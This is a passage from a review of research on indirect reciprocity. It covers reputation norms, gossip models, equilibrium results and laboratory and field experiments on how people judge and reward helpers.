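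Cooperation under the four successful norms peaked at scales with a medium number of levels. A longer scale protects good players from misjudgment, but it also means observers take longer to stop helping a player who refuses to help. For consistent standing, going from two levels to three reduced the norm's share of the population from 89% to 46%.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, kept the two labels but let observers look at several acts before choosing between them. Under their simplest successful rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer watches two acts and calls the donor good if at least one of them was good. If a single act looks good with probability p, the observer calls the donor good with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.9 that is 99%, compared with 81% if the observer requires both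 acts to be good.

The gain compounds, because discriminators who think well of more people also help more people. For image scoring in a population of discriminators, with 2% error rates in both acting and judging, the paper's equations imply that observers think well of about 34% of players if they see one action, and of more than 99% if they see two and forgive one bad one. Strict observers, who require both actions to be good, think well of almost nobody. The tolerant rule also lets stern judging work with private opinions, since two observers who disagree about some recipients can still both find one good act among the two they see.

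The rule worked when the benefit of helping was between 1.5 and 10 times its cost, provided errors were not too common. It also worked when some of the population used image scoring and the rest used stern judging. When players could choose how many acts to look at, with no payoff penalty for looking at more, they usually evolved to use the smallest number above one. Observers who look at more acts judge others to be good more readily, and players who look at fewer can exploit this by occasionally refusing to help without losing their good reputation.

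Schmid and colleagues find that stern judging fails even with graded scores, while Michel-Mata and colleagues find that it can succeed when judges look twice. The results differ partly because Schmid and colleagues' simulations repeatedly return to populations of refusers, which a single newcomer then has to invade. Michel-Mata and colleagues start from many different mixtures of strategies, but they also find that a rare stern judge who looks twice cannot invade a population of refusers. Both methods make opinions robust to error, but neither gives stern judges a way to start helping where hardly anybody does.

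### How much gossip restores agreement

Theorists have often justified public assessment by supposing that people gossip until they agree. Kawakatsu and colleagues worked out how much gossip that would take. In one version of their model, each person consults a common source with probability Q and adopts its opinion. Two people both consult the source with probability Q², and then they always agree. Otherwise they agree as often as before, so gossip multiplies the rate of disagreement by 1 − Q².

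In the other version there is no common source, and in each round everybody adopts the opinion of a random peer. In a population of N, two people pick the same peer with probability 1/N, so each round removes a fraction 1/N of the remaining disagreement. After N rounds about 37% of the initial disagreement is left, the same as if each person had consulted a common source with probability 80%. According to *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), the model reduces to solitary private judgment with no gossip and becomes public assessment with endless gossip.

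For stern judging with 1% assessment errors and no slips by donors, the equations imply that discriminators can resist a few refusers once Q exceeds about 42% if b is three times c. That corresponds to roughly ten rounds of peer gossip in a population of 50. If b is only 1.5 times c, Q must exceed about 59%. These thresholds are the minimum for stability, and a population just above the minimum doesn't help much. Observers think well of only 60% of players at Q = 42%, compared with 90% at Q = 70%.

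Gossip helps cooperation even though copying a peer's opinion doesn't correct it. It turns private mistakes into shared ones, so a refusal based on such a mistake still looks justified to everyone. For this to work, messages only need to pass on opinions faithfully. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that biased gossip, which spreads false good or bad reports, can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues more generally that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information.

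Gossip can also help people avoid free riders. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016), agents use what they hear to choose partners for shared projects. In one set of simulations, cooperation died out at every group size without gossip, but survived in groups of three or more when agents had five stages of gossip.

Recent models also cover reputations that are neither fully public nor fully private. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), one randomly chosen member of each group watches a donor and broadcasts a judgment to the rest of the group. Members of the same group therefore always agree, but two groups can hold opposite opinions of the same person.

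### Who can see, and whether the game ends

People have to learn of an act before they can agree or disagree about it. Zhu and colleagues, who later tested language-model agents in such games, prove four results about when self-interested players will help. Their players alternate between donor and recipient, and no two players meet more than once. The discount factor γ again measures how much players value the next round's payoff relative to the present one. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, even after another player has deviated.

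If everyone knows which round of the donor game is the last, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to donate in every round, even with a complete public record.

Refusing is also the only equilibrium in an endless game with private monitoring, where only the donor and the recipient learn what the donor did. (Under private assessment, bystanders may see the act but judge it separately.) The donor loses c by helping and gets nothing back, because the recipient will never meet the donor again and nobody else can react. This assumes that the recipient's reaction never reaches the donor through other people, which it might in a small, closed group if someone who is refused starts refusing others.

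In an endless game with a public record, helping can be an equilibrium if γ is at least c/b. The proof uses a strategy in which everyone helps until somebody refuses, and then everyone refuses forever. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on, which is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) in total. A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on. But even one accidental refusal ends all helping. Among 50 players, with 25 donors in each round who each refuse by mistake 1% of the time, this would happen after four or five rounds on average.

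In the fourth result, public gossip replaces the public record. Only the recipient sees the act, and the recipient then broadcasts a message about it to everyone. If recipients tell the truth, helping can again be an equilibrium when γ is at least c/b. In the proof, donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing and help everyone else.

This strategy has the same flaw as image scoring. A donor who refuses a reported player is truthfully reported and loses all future help, so the donor would do better to help whenever γ exceeds c/b. The result still holds if players instead apply simple standing to the message log. A donor who wrongly refuses then saves c but loses b one round later, so helping a good recipient is at least as good as refusing whenever γb is at least c, and refusing a bad one brings no later loss.

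Truthful gossip is only weakly supported in either version, because recipients do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth about a donor. Their reports don't affect how others will treat them. A small reward for flattering donors, or a slightly lower payoff for sending a message, would make honesty unprofitable.

Universal refusal remains an equilibrium in all four settings, since a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps. Gossip alone does not remove this equilibrium. If donors ignore messages, recipients have no reason to make them informative, which in turn gives donors no reason to use them. A discount factor above c/b makes mutual help possible, but only if the players already expect one another to act on reputations.

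## Laboratory experiments: do people use image scoring or standing?

Theorists faulted image scoring because it penalizes people for refusing to help a refuser. Experimenters have been testing since 2000 whether people actually judge one another this way. The question is hard to answer because image scoring and simple standing differ only in how they judge a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, and donors who follow either norm refuse to help bad recipients.

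Suppose Ben has refused everyone so far, and Ann now refuses Ben. Ann could do this under either norm, so the experimenter has to look at whether Cara then helps Ann. If Cara uses image scoring, she holds the refusal against Ann, and if she uses simple standing, she excuses it. An experiment therefore needs many donors in Cara's position who know both that Ann refused and whom she refused. It also has to separate Cara's opinion of Ann from Cara's other motives, such as protecting her own reputation.

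### Helpers receive more help

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) ran the first experiment of this kind, with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. The students played under pseudonyms, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and knew not to expect direct reciprocity. Before choosing, the donor saw every "yes" and "no" the recipient had given as a donor so far.

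In seven of the eight groups, recipients who received money had a higher image score on average than those who received nothing. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that donors who rarely gave saved their money for recipients with very high scores. This is good evidence of downstream reciprocity, but it doesn't favor image scoring over standing, because a player who has mostly helped looks good under both norms.

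### Planting a player who always refuses

The next experiment, reported by Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested the case where the norms disagree. In each of 23 groups of seven, the experimenters secretly instructed one member, the "NO-player", to refuse every request. The other six soon had reason to refuse the NO-player in return, and the experimenters tracked how often those six were then refused help over 16 rounds.

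Donors who had refused to help the NO-player were themselves refused help almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They seemed to expect this, because they made up for the refusal by being more generous to everyone else, which would be pointless if they believed that others excused the refusal.

The result is evidence against both simple standing and stern judging, because Ann's refusal is justified under both. It fits shunning as well as image scoring, because under either rule anyone who refuses to help a bad recipient gets a bad reputation. The two rules differ only in the reputation given to people who help a bad recipient, and few players helped someone who never gave.

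Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing may demand too much working memory. To excuse Ann, Cara must remember whom Ann refused and what that person had done before, and a single gap in this information can leave Cara unable to judge. Gaps matter much less for image scoring. In Milinski's example, an observer who has missed a few decisions by a person with a score of +15 will still give that person a clearly positive score.

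The experiment partly tested this explanation. Twelve groups received second-order information as well as the recipient's own record, while eleven received only the record. If memory were the obstacle, the extra information should have moved the first twelve groups closer to standing, but it made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks this is probably because everyone had watched all the earlier encounters anyway. The extra information therefore reduced how much players had to remember but gave them little they hadn't already had a chance to learn.

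### Adding second-order information

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, more tightly controlled what players could learn. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at Penn State University, sat in screened cubicles and played 14 rounds by computer, never meeting the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Donors learned either nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last choice as a donor, or that choice and the last choice of the person it affected. A donor who saw both choices could tell whether a recipient who had refused to help had refused a helper or someone who had also refused.

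At the higher cost, the ranking was as predicted. Both sessions with second-order information had more helping than both sessions with first-order information, which had more than both sessions without any. Six sessions, two of each kind, can be ranked in 90 ways, so this ordering would arise by chance about 1% of the time. At the lower cost, the sessions with second-order information again had the most helping, but first-order information was not clearly better than none. Bolton and colleagues suggest that when helping is cheap, more people may help regardless of the recipient's record.

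Second-order information raised helping at both costs, so these findings look rather different on this point from those of the NO-player experiment, although Milinski's review describes them as similar. But the evidence consists of only two sessions per condition. Donors helped 71% of recipients who had helped on their last turn and 37% of those who had refused. The gap was about as wide when Bolton and colleagues sorted donors by their own experience. Of donors who had received help on their last turn as recipient, 71% helped, compared with 33% of those who had not. That looks like upstream reciprocity, although part of it may arise because habitual helpers both give and receive more.

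Everyone knew that round 14 was the last. For self-interested players, the only equilibrium is then for everyone to refuse to help in every round. Yet people helped substantially in almost every condition, even without reputation information. Helping fell towards the end, and the final round had the lowest rate in 10 of the 12 sessions. People evidently respond to an approaching end without reasoning backwards from it to the first round.

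### Helping to protect one's own record

A donor who helps someone with a good record may be rewarding that record or improving their own. Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, found signs of both motives. They showed donors the recipient's recent decisions, using neutral labels for the two choices. Many donors responded to the recipient's record, but a substantial number also considered their own. Players met the same partners repeatedly in random order, and the experimenters led them to believe that the group was twice its real size. Bolton and colleagues point out that direct reciprocity could therefore have contributed to the helping, depending on how likely players thought they were to meet again.

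In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated the motives for helping by hiding half the records. In each of five sessions, 16 students in Zurich played 80 rounds, in which helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. Each player's record was public for 40 rounds and private for the other 40. When a record was public, donors could see how often the player had helped in the player's last five turns. When it was private, donors saw nothing, so the player could not build a reputation by helping. The experimenters cleared all records at the halfway point.

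| | Recipient's record is public | Recipient's record is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's record is public** | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| **Donor's record is private** | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Making the donor's record public doubled the rate of helping. Strategic reputation-building cannot explain all of the helping, though, because donors with private records still helped about a third of the time, and they helped recipients with better records more often. None of them helped a recipient who had helped only once in five turns, although there were few such cases. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this behavior pure indirect reciprocity and describe their result as the first clear laboratory evidence of it.

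Donors with public records were more generous to everyone, but they distinguished less between good and bad recipients. Theorists had already found this weakness in image scoring, which gives donors who care about their own reputation a reason to help even people who had refused to help others. The players had little choice but to judge one another by image scoring, since they couldn't see whom a player had refused.

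A record that covers several decisions leaves room for an occasional refusal. Participants whose public record showed four helpful acts out of five earned the most, averaging 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for those with a perfect record. Four was also the most common public score, while the most common private score was zero.

Of the 80 players, 43 helped at least twice as often in the half where their record was public as in the half where it was private, and 20 of those never helped in the private half. Nearly half of all players clearly favored recipients with better records, including 8 of the 20 who helped only in public. Players who responded strongly to having a public record, but not to the recipient's record, earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Those who rewarded good records and paid little attention to their own earned 0.69 times the average. This second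 group maintains the reputation system by rewarding good records, and it would have disappeared if players had copied the highest earners.

Other experiments show how quickly people stop helping strategically when it no longer benefits them. Milinski's review describes groups that alternated between a donor game and a public goods game, in which members decide whether to pay into a common pot. Players who had not contributed received less help in the next donor game, and contributions stayed high. When the experimenters announced after round 16 that no more donor games would follow, contributions collapsed. In another experiment, each player had one pseudonym for both games and another for the public goods game only. Players contributed much more under the pseudonym they also used in the donor game.

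Scores sustain cooperation less well when people play only the group game. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) tested several ways of scoring players in group games and saw cooperation decline steadily under every one. In the alternating design, by contrast, a donor could refuse to help one free rider without withholding help from the rest of the group.

### Classifying people by strategy

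Averages can hide differences in the rules people follow, so Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*, tried to identify each participant's strategy. The 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors always saw the recipient's last three choices and could pay a small amount to see what the recipient had known when making them.

Helping cost 200 francs of experimental money and gave the recipient 250. Donors had a third option, to pay 50 francs to "hurt" the recipient, which took 250 francs from the recipient in one treatment and was purely symbolic in the other. Ule and colleagues could match a strategy to 87% of players in the symbolic treatment and 95% in the harmful one. The table shows how common each strategy was among those players and what it earned per round. If everyone had always helped, each player would have averaged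 25 francs per round.

| Strategy | Symbolic: share | Symbolic: francs | Harmful: share | Harmful: francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring, never hurts** | 50.0% | 14.3 | 39.5% | 14.8 |
| **Image scoring, sometimes hurts** | none | – | 5.3% | −5.4 |
| **Standing, never hurts** | 25.0% | 11.3 | 17.1% | 13.8 |
| **Standing, sometimes hurts** | none | – | 7.9% | 6.4 |
| **Helps only to repair own record** | 7.7% | 17.6 | 10.5% | 14.2 |
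| **Never helps** | 9.6% | 23.7 | 10.5% | 6.2 |
| **Always helps** | 7.7% | 4.8 | 9.2% | 7.5 |

Image scoring was about twice as common as standing, but a quarter of the classified players in each treatment used standing. In both treatments, players who used standing and never hurt anyone earned slightly less than comparable image scorers. Theorists prefer standing because a population that uses it can resist invasion, but that gives no immediate advantage to one person in a mixed group.

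Players who refused everybody earned the most when hurting was symbolic and close to the least when it was harmful. Donors hurt these refusers in about one encounter in eight. Since players are recipients half the time, this cost refusers roughly 0.128 × 250 ÷ 2 = 16 francs per round, nearly the whole difference between the two treatments. The comparison between rewarders and refusers is less secure than it looks in the table because it rests on only a few groups. Rewarders' advantage in the harmful treatment fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

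Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, looked more closely at when people want second-order information. They kept the 100 rounds, groups of ten, costs and benefits, but removed the option to hurt. Each of the 160 participants, when acting as donor, saw the recipient's last three choices in random order. In six groups, the donor could click on one of those choices to see, for free, the record the recipient had seen when making it. In six other groups, a click cost 5 points, and the remaining four groups did not have this option.

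Donors who had the button used it in about a third of their decisions, mostly to find out why someone had refused. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when donors had to pay for it. Donors asked most often about recipients with mixed records. Swakman and colleagues conclude that donors use second-order information as a tie-breaker when the recipient's own record isn't enough to decide.

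When donors looked into a recipient's refusal to help, their decision depended strongly on whom the recipient had refused. They tended to help the recipient if that person had also refused to help, and to turn the recipient away if that person had helped. When donors looked into an act of help, they were somewhat more generous if it had gone to a cooperative person, but this effect was much weaker.

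The most common strategy was still to rely on first-order information alone. Players using this strategy helped 81% of recipients who had helped all three times and 4% of those who had refused all three times. A substantial proportion of the players who could look up second-order information did so and responded to it consistently. All but one of them responded to the reasons for refusals, as standing requires. The exception rewarded people for helping cooperative recipients, which is an element of stern judging.

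This method probably undercounts people who use standing. Players could qualify only if they had requested the same kind of information at least five times and their choices showed a statistically significant response to it. Someone who would excuse a justified refusal but seldom checks for one would be classified as a first-order player or left unclassified. The procedure left 29 of the 160 players unclassified.

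It is less clear whether the button made groups more cooperative. Donors helped 60% of the time when the information was free, 51% when it cost 5 points and 48% when it was unavailable, but with so few groups these differences could be due to chance. Helping held steady until the last few rounds when the information was free, but declined over the session in the other two conditions.

The mixture of strategies may itself help keep people cooperating. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) analyzed a model with several ways of judging others and found that multiple strategies coexist in every evolutionarily stable outcome with cooperation. In their laboratory experiment, more than 75% of participants played strategies from the predicted set. Most of the models that produced the leading eight assume instead that everyone judges by the same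 norm.

### How people rate a justified refusal

Donations reveal an assessment norm only indirectly, because a donor may think well of the recipient and still prefer to keep the money. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people for their opinions instead. They recruited three separate groups of 200 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. One group read about a restaurant worker who asks a colleague to take over a night shift, another about a neighbor seeking personal advice, and the third about a donor game. In each scenario, the person asking for help had either a good or a bad reputation, and the other person either helped or refused.

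Participants rated the donor on three five-point questions, such as whether they liked him, which gives totals from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9. The median ratings were:

| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Donor game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helped a good person** | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| **Helped a bad person** | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| **Refused a bad person** | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Refused a good person** | 6 | 6 | 8 |

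In all three stories, the median rating of a justified refusal was 9, the midpoint of the scale. The ratings formed a single peak in the middle, whereas an even mixture of image scorers, who call such a refusal bad, and followers of standing, who call it good, would have produced two separate clusters. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgment. They leave open whether a middling rating means "this doesn't change my opinion" or "I don't know".

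The gap between the last two rows depends on the story. In the stories about restaurant workers and neighbors, participants rated refusing a good person three points below refusing a bad one, but in the donor game the difference was one point. People therefore seem to use second-order information less in an abstract game about money than in everyday life. Nearly all the other evidence comes from such games, so it may understate how readily people excuse a refusal elsewhere.

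If a justified refusal leaves people's opinion of the donor unchanged, their opinion afterwards must depend on what they thought before. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) tested this with 1,850 responses from Japanese participants. Each participant judged one of 18 scenarios, which combined three descriptions of the donor, three of the recipient and two possible acts. The descriptions were good, bad or no information, which participants treated as neutral.

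The ratings fell into three clusters that fit a simple rule. Helping moves a donor up one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, whoever the recipient is. Refusing moves the donor down one level, unless the recipient is bad, in which case the donor's rating doesn't change.

With the neutral level removed, this is the L1 (standing) rule, one of the leading eight, rather than simple standing. The difference matters when opinions are private. In Schmid and colleagues' model with graded scores, L1 sustained high cooperation but simple standing did not. People's judgments thus resemble a combination that theorists had found to be robust, L1 with graded scores, although their model used scales with more than three levels.

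Yamamoto and colleagues also simulated a population that shares this three-level norm, with public reputations, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. In one run, where intended help failed 2% of the time and new strategies entered at a rate of 2%, most players came to help anyone who was good or neutral, and almost everybody received help. With 5% failures and a 1% rate of new strategies, the population settled on helping only neutral players, and about a third of encounters ended in help. This odd strategy is possible because a good player who refuses once falls only to neutral. The simulations did not include mistaken judgments by observers, which do the most damage in models with private opinions.

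### Where the results agree and conflict

Both experiments that classified individuals found that first-order scoring is the most common way of deciding whom to help, and that a sizeable minority of people uses second-order information. These results conflict mainly with the NO-player experiment, in which donors received less help after refusing someone who never gave.

A mixture of strategies would account for much of that. In Ule and colleagues' symbolic treatment, there were two image scorers for every player who used standing. If the 2001 groups had the same mixture, people who refused the NO-player would have received about two thirds of the extra refusals that pure image scoring predicts. That result would be closer to image scoring than to standing, as Milinski and colleagues found, even though a third of the donors would have excused those people.

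Gradual reputations could have widened the gap. Under the three-level rule, a donor who refuses to help the NO-player keeps the same reputation, while a neutral donor who meets someone else can improve theirs by helping. The first donor then has a worse reputation than the second, even though the rule doesn't penalize the refusal.

Memory load explains only some of the remaining differences. Swakman and colleagues showed each donor three choices and let them open one more record, and many donors then behaved as standing predicts. They suggest that participants in the earlier experiments may have had too much information to combine. Yet first-order scoring was the most common strategy among their players, although most of them could look up second-order information with one click. Participants in the scenario studies didn't have to remember anything, since the relevant facts were in the text,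 and they still declined to call a justified refusal good. Milinski reports a similar reluctance in experiments on punishment, where people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is deserved.

These results show little sign of stern judging, the norm that did best in several models with public reputations. It requires people to condemn anyone who helps a bad recipient, but the Japanese participants rated such donors almost as highly as those who had helped a good recipient. The Dutch players favored recipients who had helped cooperative people, but only slightly, and only one player did so consistently enough to stand out. The two groups differed in nationality, age and whether they had money at stake, so it is unclear which difference explains the slight disagreement between their results.

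## Experiments with people on gossip and being watched

In most of the experiments described so far, a computer showed donors an accurate record of the recipient's choices. In everyday life, people rely heavily on what others tell them, and they often don't know who will hear about their own behavior. Experimenters therefore vary what participants are told about one another (a record, another player's comment, or both) and who finds out about their choices.

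These two changes test different things. When Cara decides whether to help Ann, she may be responding to Ann's reputation, based on what she has heard, or protecting her own reputation with the people who will hear about her decision. Indirect reciprocity needs both, because a good reputation is worth protecting only if other people respond to it. Engelmann and Fischbacher separated the two by hiding half of the players' records, but many gossip experiments change what players hear about others and who will hear about them at the same time.

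### Gossip beside the true record

Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, reports an experiment first published with three colleagues in 2007. In groups of nine, 126 biology students in Germany and Austria played a donor game in which helping cost the donor €1.25 and gave the recipient €2. After six rounds, each student saw another player's past choices and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about them. In later rounds, some donors saw the recipient's six choices, and others saw only a comment by someone who had never played with that recipient.

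The students wrote honestly, commenting more favorably on players who had helped more often. But readers missed much of this information. When donors saw the record, the fitted rate of helping rose from 27% for recipients who had always refused to 79% for those who had always helped. When donors read a single comment, it rose only from 48% to 60%, which could be due to chance. Readers also interpreted comments rather differently from the writers, whose own ratings accounted for only about 10% of the variation in readers' ratings. These figures suggest that one short comment transmits only a little social information, although Sommerfeld concludes that gossip transmits it successfully.

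The experimenters also tested what happens when gossip conflicts with the record. Each student saw the same six choices twice, once with a favorable comment such as "generous player!" and once with an unfavorable one such as "nasty miser". The experimenters had prepared the comments in advance but told students that the comments described the choices on the screen. The two comments could not both be accurate, and Sommerfeld expected students to ignore gossip that contradicted the record.

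| What the donor saw | Donors who helped |
|---|---|
| **Record only** | 62% |
| **Record and favorable comment** | 75% |
| **Record and unfavorable comment** | 50% |

Between the two rounds with comments, 44% of the students changed their decision. Of these, 79% (about 35% of all students) helped after the favorable comment and refused after the unfavorable one. Another 9% of all students did the opposite, so some students would probably have changed their minds anyway. The 25-point difference in helping therefore measures the comments' influence better than the 44% does.

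In another pair of rounds, donors read a comment about the recipient and another about the writer of that comment. Learning whether the writer was generous or mean made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one in the table. Donors may have thought that a player's generosity was a poor guide to their honesty.

### Several comments, and false ones

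One comment may be a poor guide, but people often hear several. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, tested this with 132 students. Each donor met the same recipient three times without knowing it and saw either the recipient's six choices, one comment, or three comments by different players. The fitted rates of helping were:

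| What the donor saw | Recipient had helped once in six rounds | Recipient had helped all six times |
|---|---|---|
| **The record** | 37% | 80% |
| **One comment** | 26% | 75% |
| **Three comments** | 16% | 84% |

Donors distinguished more sharply between good and bad recipients after reading three comments than after seeing the record. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to follow others' judgments than to form their own. A single comment also worked better than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because readers now knew that every comment was based on all six choices. Some of the earlier comments had been based on only two.

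Comments even influenced how people played a different game, the trust game. In it, a sender can give a receiver money, which triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. Senders with €6 rated how favorable the comments about the receiver were on a seven-point scale, and they gave about €0.47 more for each extra point. This extra trust was unfounded, because the experimenters had prepared the comments without regard to how the receiver had behaved. Honest comments might have been a useful guide, since students who had helped more often at the start of the experiment also returned more as receivers.

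To test how much a single misleading comment matters, the experimenters used prepared comments of the same kind in the donor game. Donors helped 32% of the time after reading two unfavorable comments and one favorable, 47% after one of each, and 71% after two favorable and one unfavorable. Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that a single inaccurate statement has little effect. But the experimenters had also made up the majority opinion in these rounds, and donors followed it. Hearing from several people therefore protects against a single liar only if most of the others tell the truth.

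As in Zhu and colleagues' model, nobody in either experiment had a reason to lie, since a comment did not affect its author's earnings. The students' honesty shows that people tend to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing, but neither experiment tested the situations in which people are most likely to lie.

In the experiment reported in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, participants adjusted reputations to what they heard even though some messages were dishonest, which suggests that people remain fairly trusting. Negative messages did more damage when competition was strong. The sender's motive also matters, according to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

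*Gossip and reputation in everyday life* draws on 309 people's reports of 5,284 occasions on which they passed on or heard gossip. Those who heard it overwhelmingly believed it, changed their opinion of the person it was about, and adjusted their intentions to help that person.

People have some defenses against dishonest gossip. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes evidence that people give gossip more credit when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider how the gossiper is related to the person being discussed. A reputation for spreading gossip can also harm the gossiper. But according to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, it is still an open question how much dishonesty a reputation system can tolerate before it breaks down.

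### Gossip and exclusion in groups

In a group project, unlike the donor game, players cannot hold back from one free rider without penalizing everyone else. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested whether gossip works better when people can use it to exclude someone. (A later study, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the design with language-model agents.)

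The 216 participants played a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each point contributed therefore returned only half a point to the person who gave it. Each participant played three versions of the game, in an order that varied between sessions. Each version lasted six rounds, in which no two people met more than once:

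- In the basic game, players saw what their partners had contributed and then moved to a new group.
- In the gossip game, each player could also send a note about one of their partners to that person's next group.
- In the third game, players read any notes and could then vote to exclude one member of their new group. Anyone with at least two votes against them sat out the round and earned nothing.

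When a group excluded someone, the experimenters multiplied the remaining three players' contributions by 1.5 instead of 2, so each contributed point still returned half a point to the player who gave it.

| Game | Total contributed, out of 60 | First round, out of 10 | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 17.54 | 4.91 | fell |
| **Gossip** | 29.79 | 6.01 | fell |
| **Gossip with exclusion** | 42.89 | 6.80 | rose |

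The totals include a zero for each round a player sat out, so participants in the third game contributed roughly 8 points per round when they were allowed to play.

In the first round, players were guarding their own reputations. Nobody had received a note yet, so they could only be reacting to the prospect of gossip or exclusion. The gap between the basic and gossip games was 1.1 points in that round and averaged 2.2 points in the next five. In those later rounds, players were also responding to what they had heard about their partners, and the design does not separate the two effects.

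Contributions still declined in the gossip game. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that people who hear about a low contributor fear being exploited and hold back, as good players do in Wei and colleagues' model of groups of three. A vote to exclude avoids this by removing only the free rider.

Players sent notes more than 80% of the times they could, although they gained nothing from it. They wrote more about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The worse the notes about someone, the more likely the next group was to exclude them. No group excluded a player who had contributed the most in the previous round.

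After returning, excluded players contributed 2.86 points more than they had before their exclusion, while the others' contributions rose by only 0.26 over the same period. Exclusion probably accounts for only part of this increase, because groups excluded people after unusually low contributions, and some of those people would have given more the next time anyway.

Exclusion also lowered earnings at first, because smaller groups had fewer contributors and a lower multiplier. The third game had the highest individual earnings by round 5 and the highest group earnings by round 6. Earnings were still rising when the game ended, so a longer game might have shown a larger benefit.

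### Gossip compared with punishment

In many public goods experiments, players can pay to reduce a free rider's earnings. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared this kind of punishment with gossip in an experiment with 265 online participants. They used the same group size, endowment and multiplier as Feinberg and colleagues, but only four rounds. Depending on the condition, players could send free notes to their partners' next groups, punish their current partners, do both, or do neither. Each point spent on punishment took three points from the target.

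Players contributed an average of 7.4 points per round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they could not, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Punishment raised contributions from 6.6 to 7.2, which could easily be due to chance, although its effect seemed to grow in the last two rounds. Earnings differed more clearly. The reported averages imply the following totals over four rounds, in which each player would have earned 80 points if everyone had contributed everything and 40 if nobody had contributed:

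| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Without gossip** | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| **With gossip** | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that gossip may be more effective and efficient than punishment. But gossip added only 3.4 points when players could not punish, compared with 13.3 when they could. Most of its benefit came from players punishing less when they could also gossip, which reduced the losses from punishment. The design also favored gossip, because notes were free while each point spent on punishment destroyed four points in total.

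Gossip had a much smaller effect on contributions here than in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment. Players without gossip already contributed more than 6 points per round, compared with fewer than 3 in Feinberg's basic game, so there was less room for improvement. Feinberg's participants also played all three versions and could notice the differences between them.

After the group game, everyone played a trust game without gossip or punishment. Participants who had previously been able to gossip sent 7.9 of their 10 points, compared with 6.4 for the others, and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. They had no gossip about their new partners to respond to and no future gossip to guard against, so perhaps the earlier game had led them to expect more cooperation from strangers.

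### Being watched outside the laboratory

Researchers can test observability without gossip by changing only whether other people can identify a helper. Yoeli and colleagues did this in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), working with a Californian electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Households could volunteer for a device that let the company turn down their air conditioning when demand was unusually high. Volunteers accepted some discomfort, and everyone on the grid benefited.

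Yoeli and colleagues invited residents of 15 housing associations to sign up on sheets posted in a shared area, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number, and others asked only for a code that did not show neighbors who had signed up. Among the 1,408 residents whose invitation explained the public benefit, 3.0% signed up by code and 8.8% by name. The company's usual $25 payment raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage points. They calculate that a payment of $174 would have been needed to match the effect of names, but this assumes that the effect of money grows in proportion to the amount.

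If residents were guarding their reputations, names should have mattered most to people who expected to keep meeting their neighbors:

| Residents | Signed up by code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| **In apartment buildings** | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| **In row houses or individual homes** | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| **Owners** | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| **Renters** | 4.5% | 5.9% |

These differences fit the prediction, and they remained when the researchers controlled for ethnicity, past electricity use and several other characteristics. A further test is less convincing. Another 1,005 residents received an invitation that didn't mention any public benefit, and 6.1% signed up by code and 8.6% by name. Yoeli and colleagues point out that names made less difference in this group, as expected if neighbors judge people only for neglecting a public good. But sign-ups by name were almost the same with either invitation.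 The gap was smaller because more people signed up by code, and concern about neighbors' opinions doesn't explain that increase.

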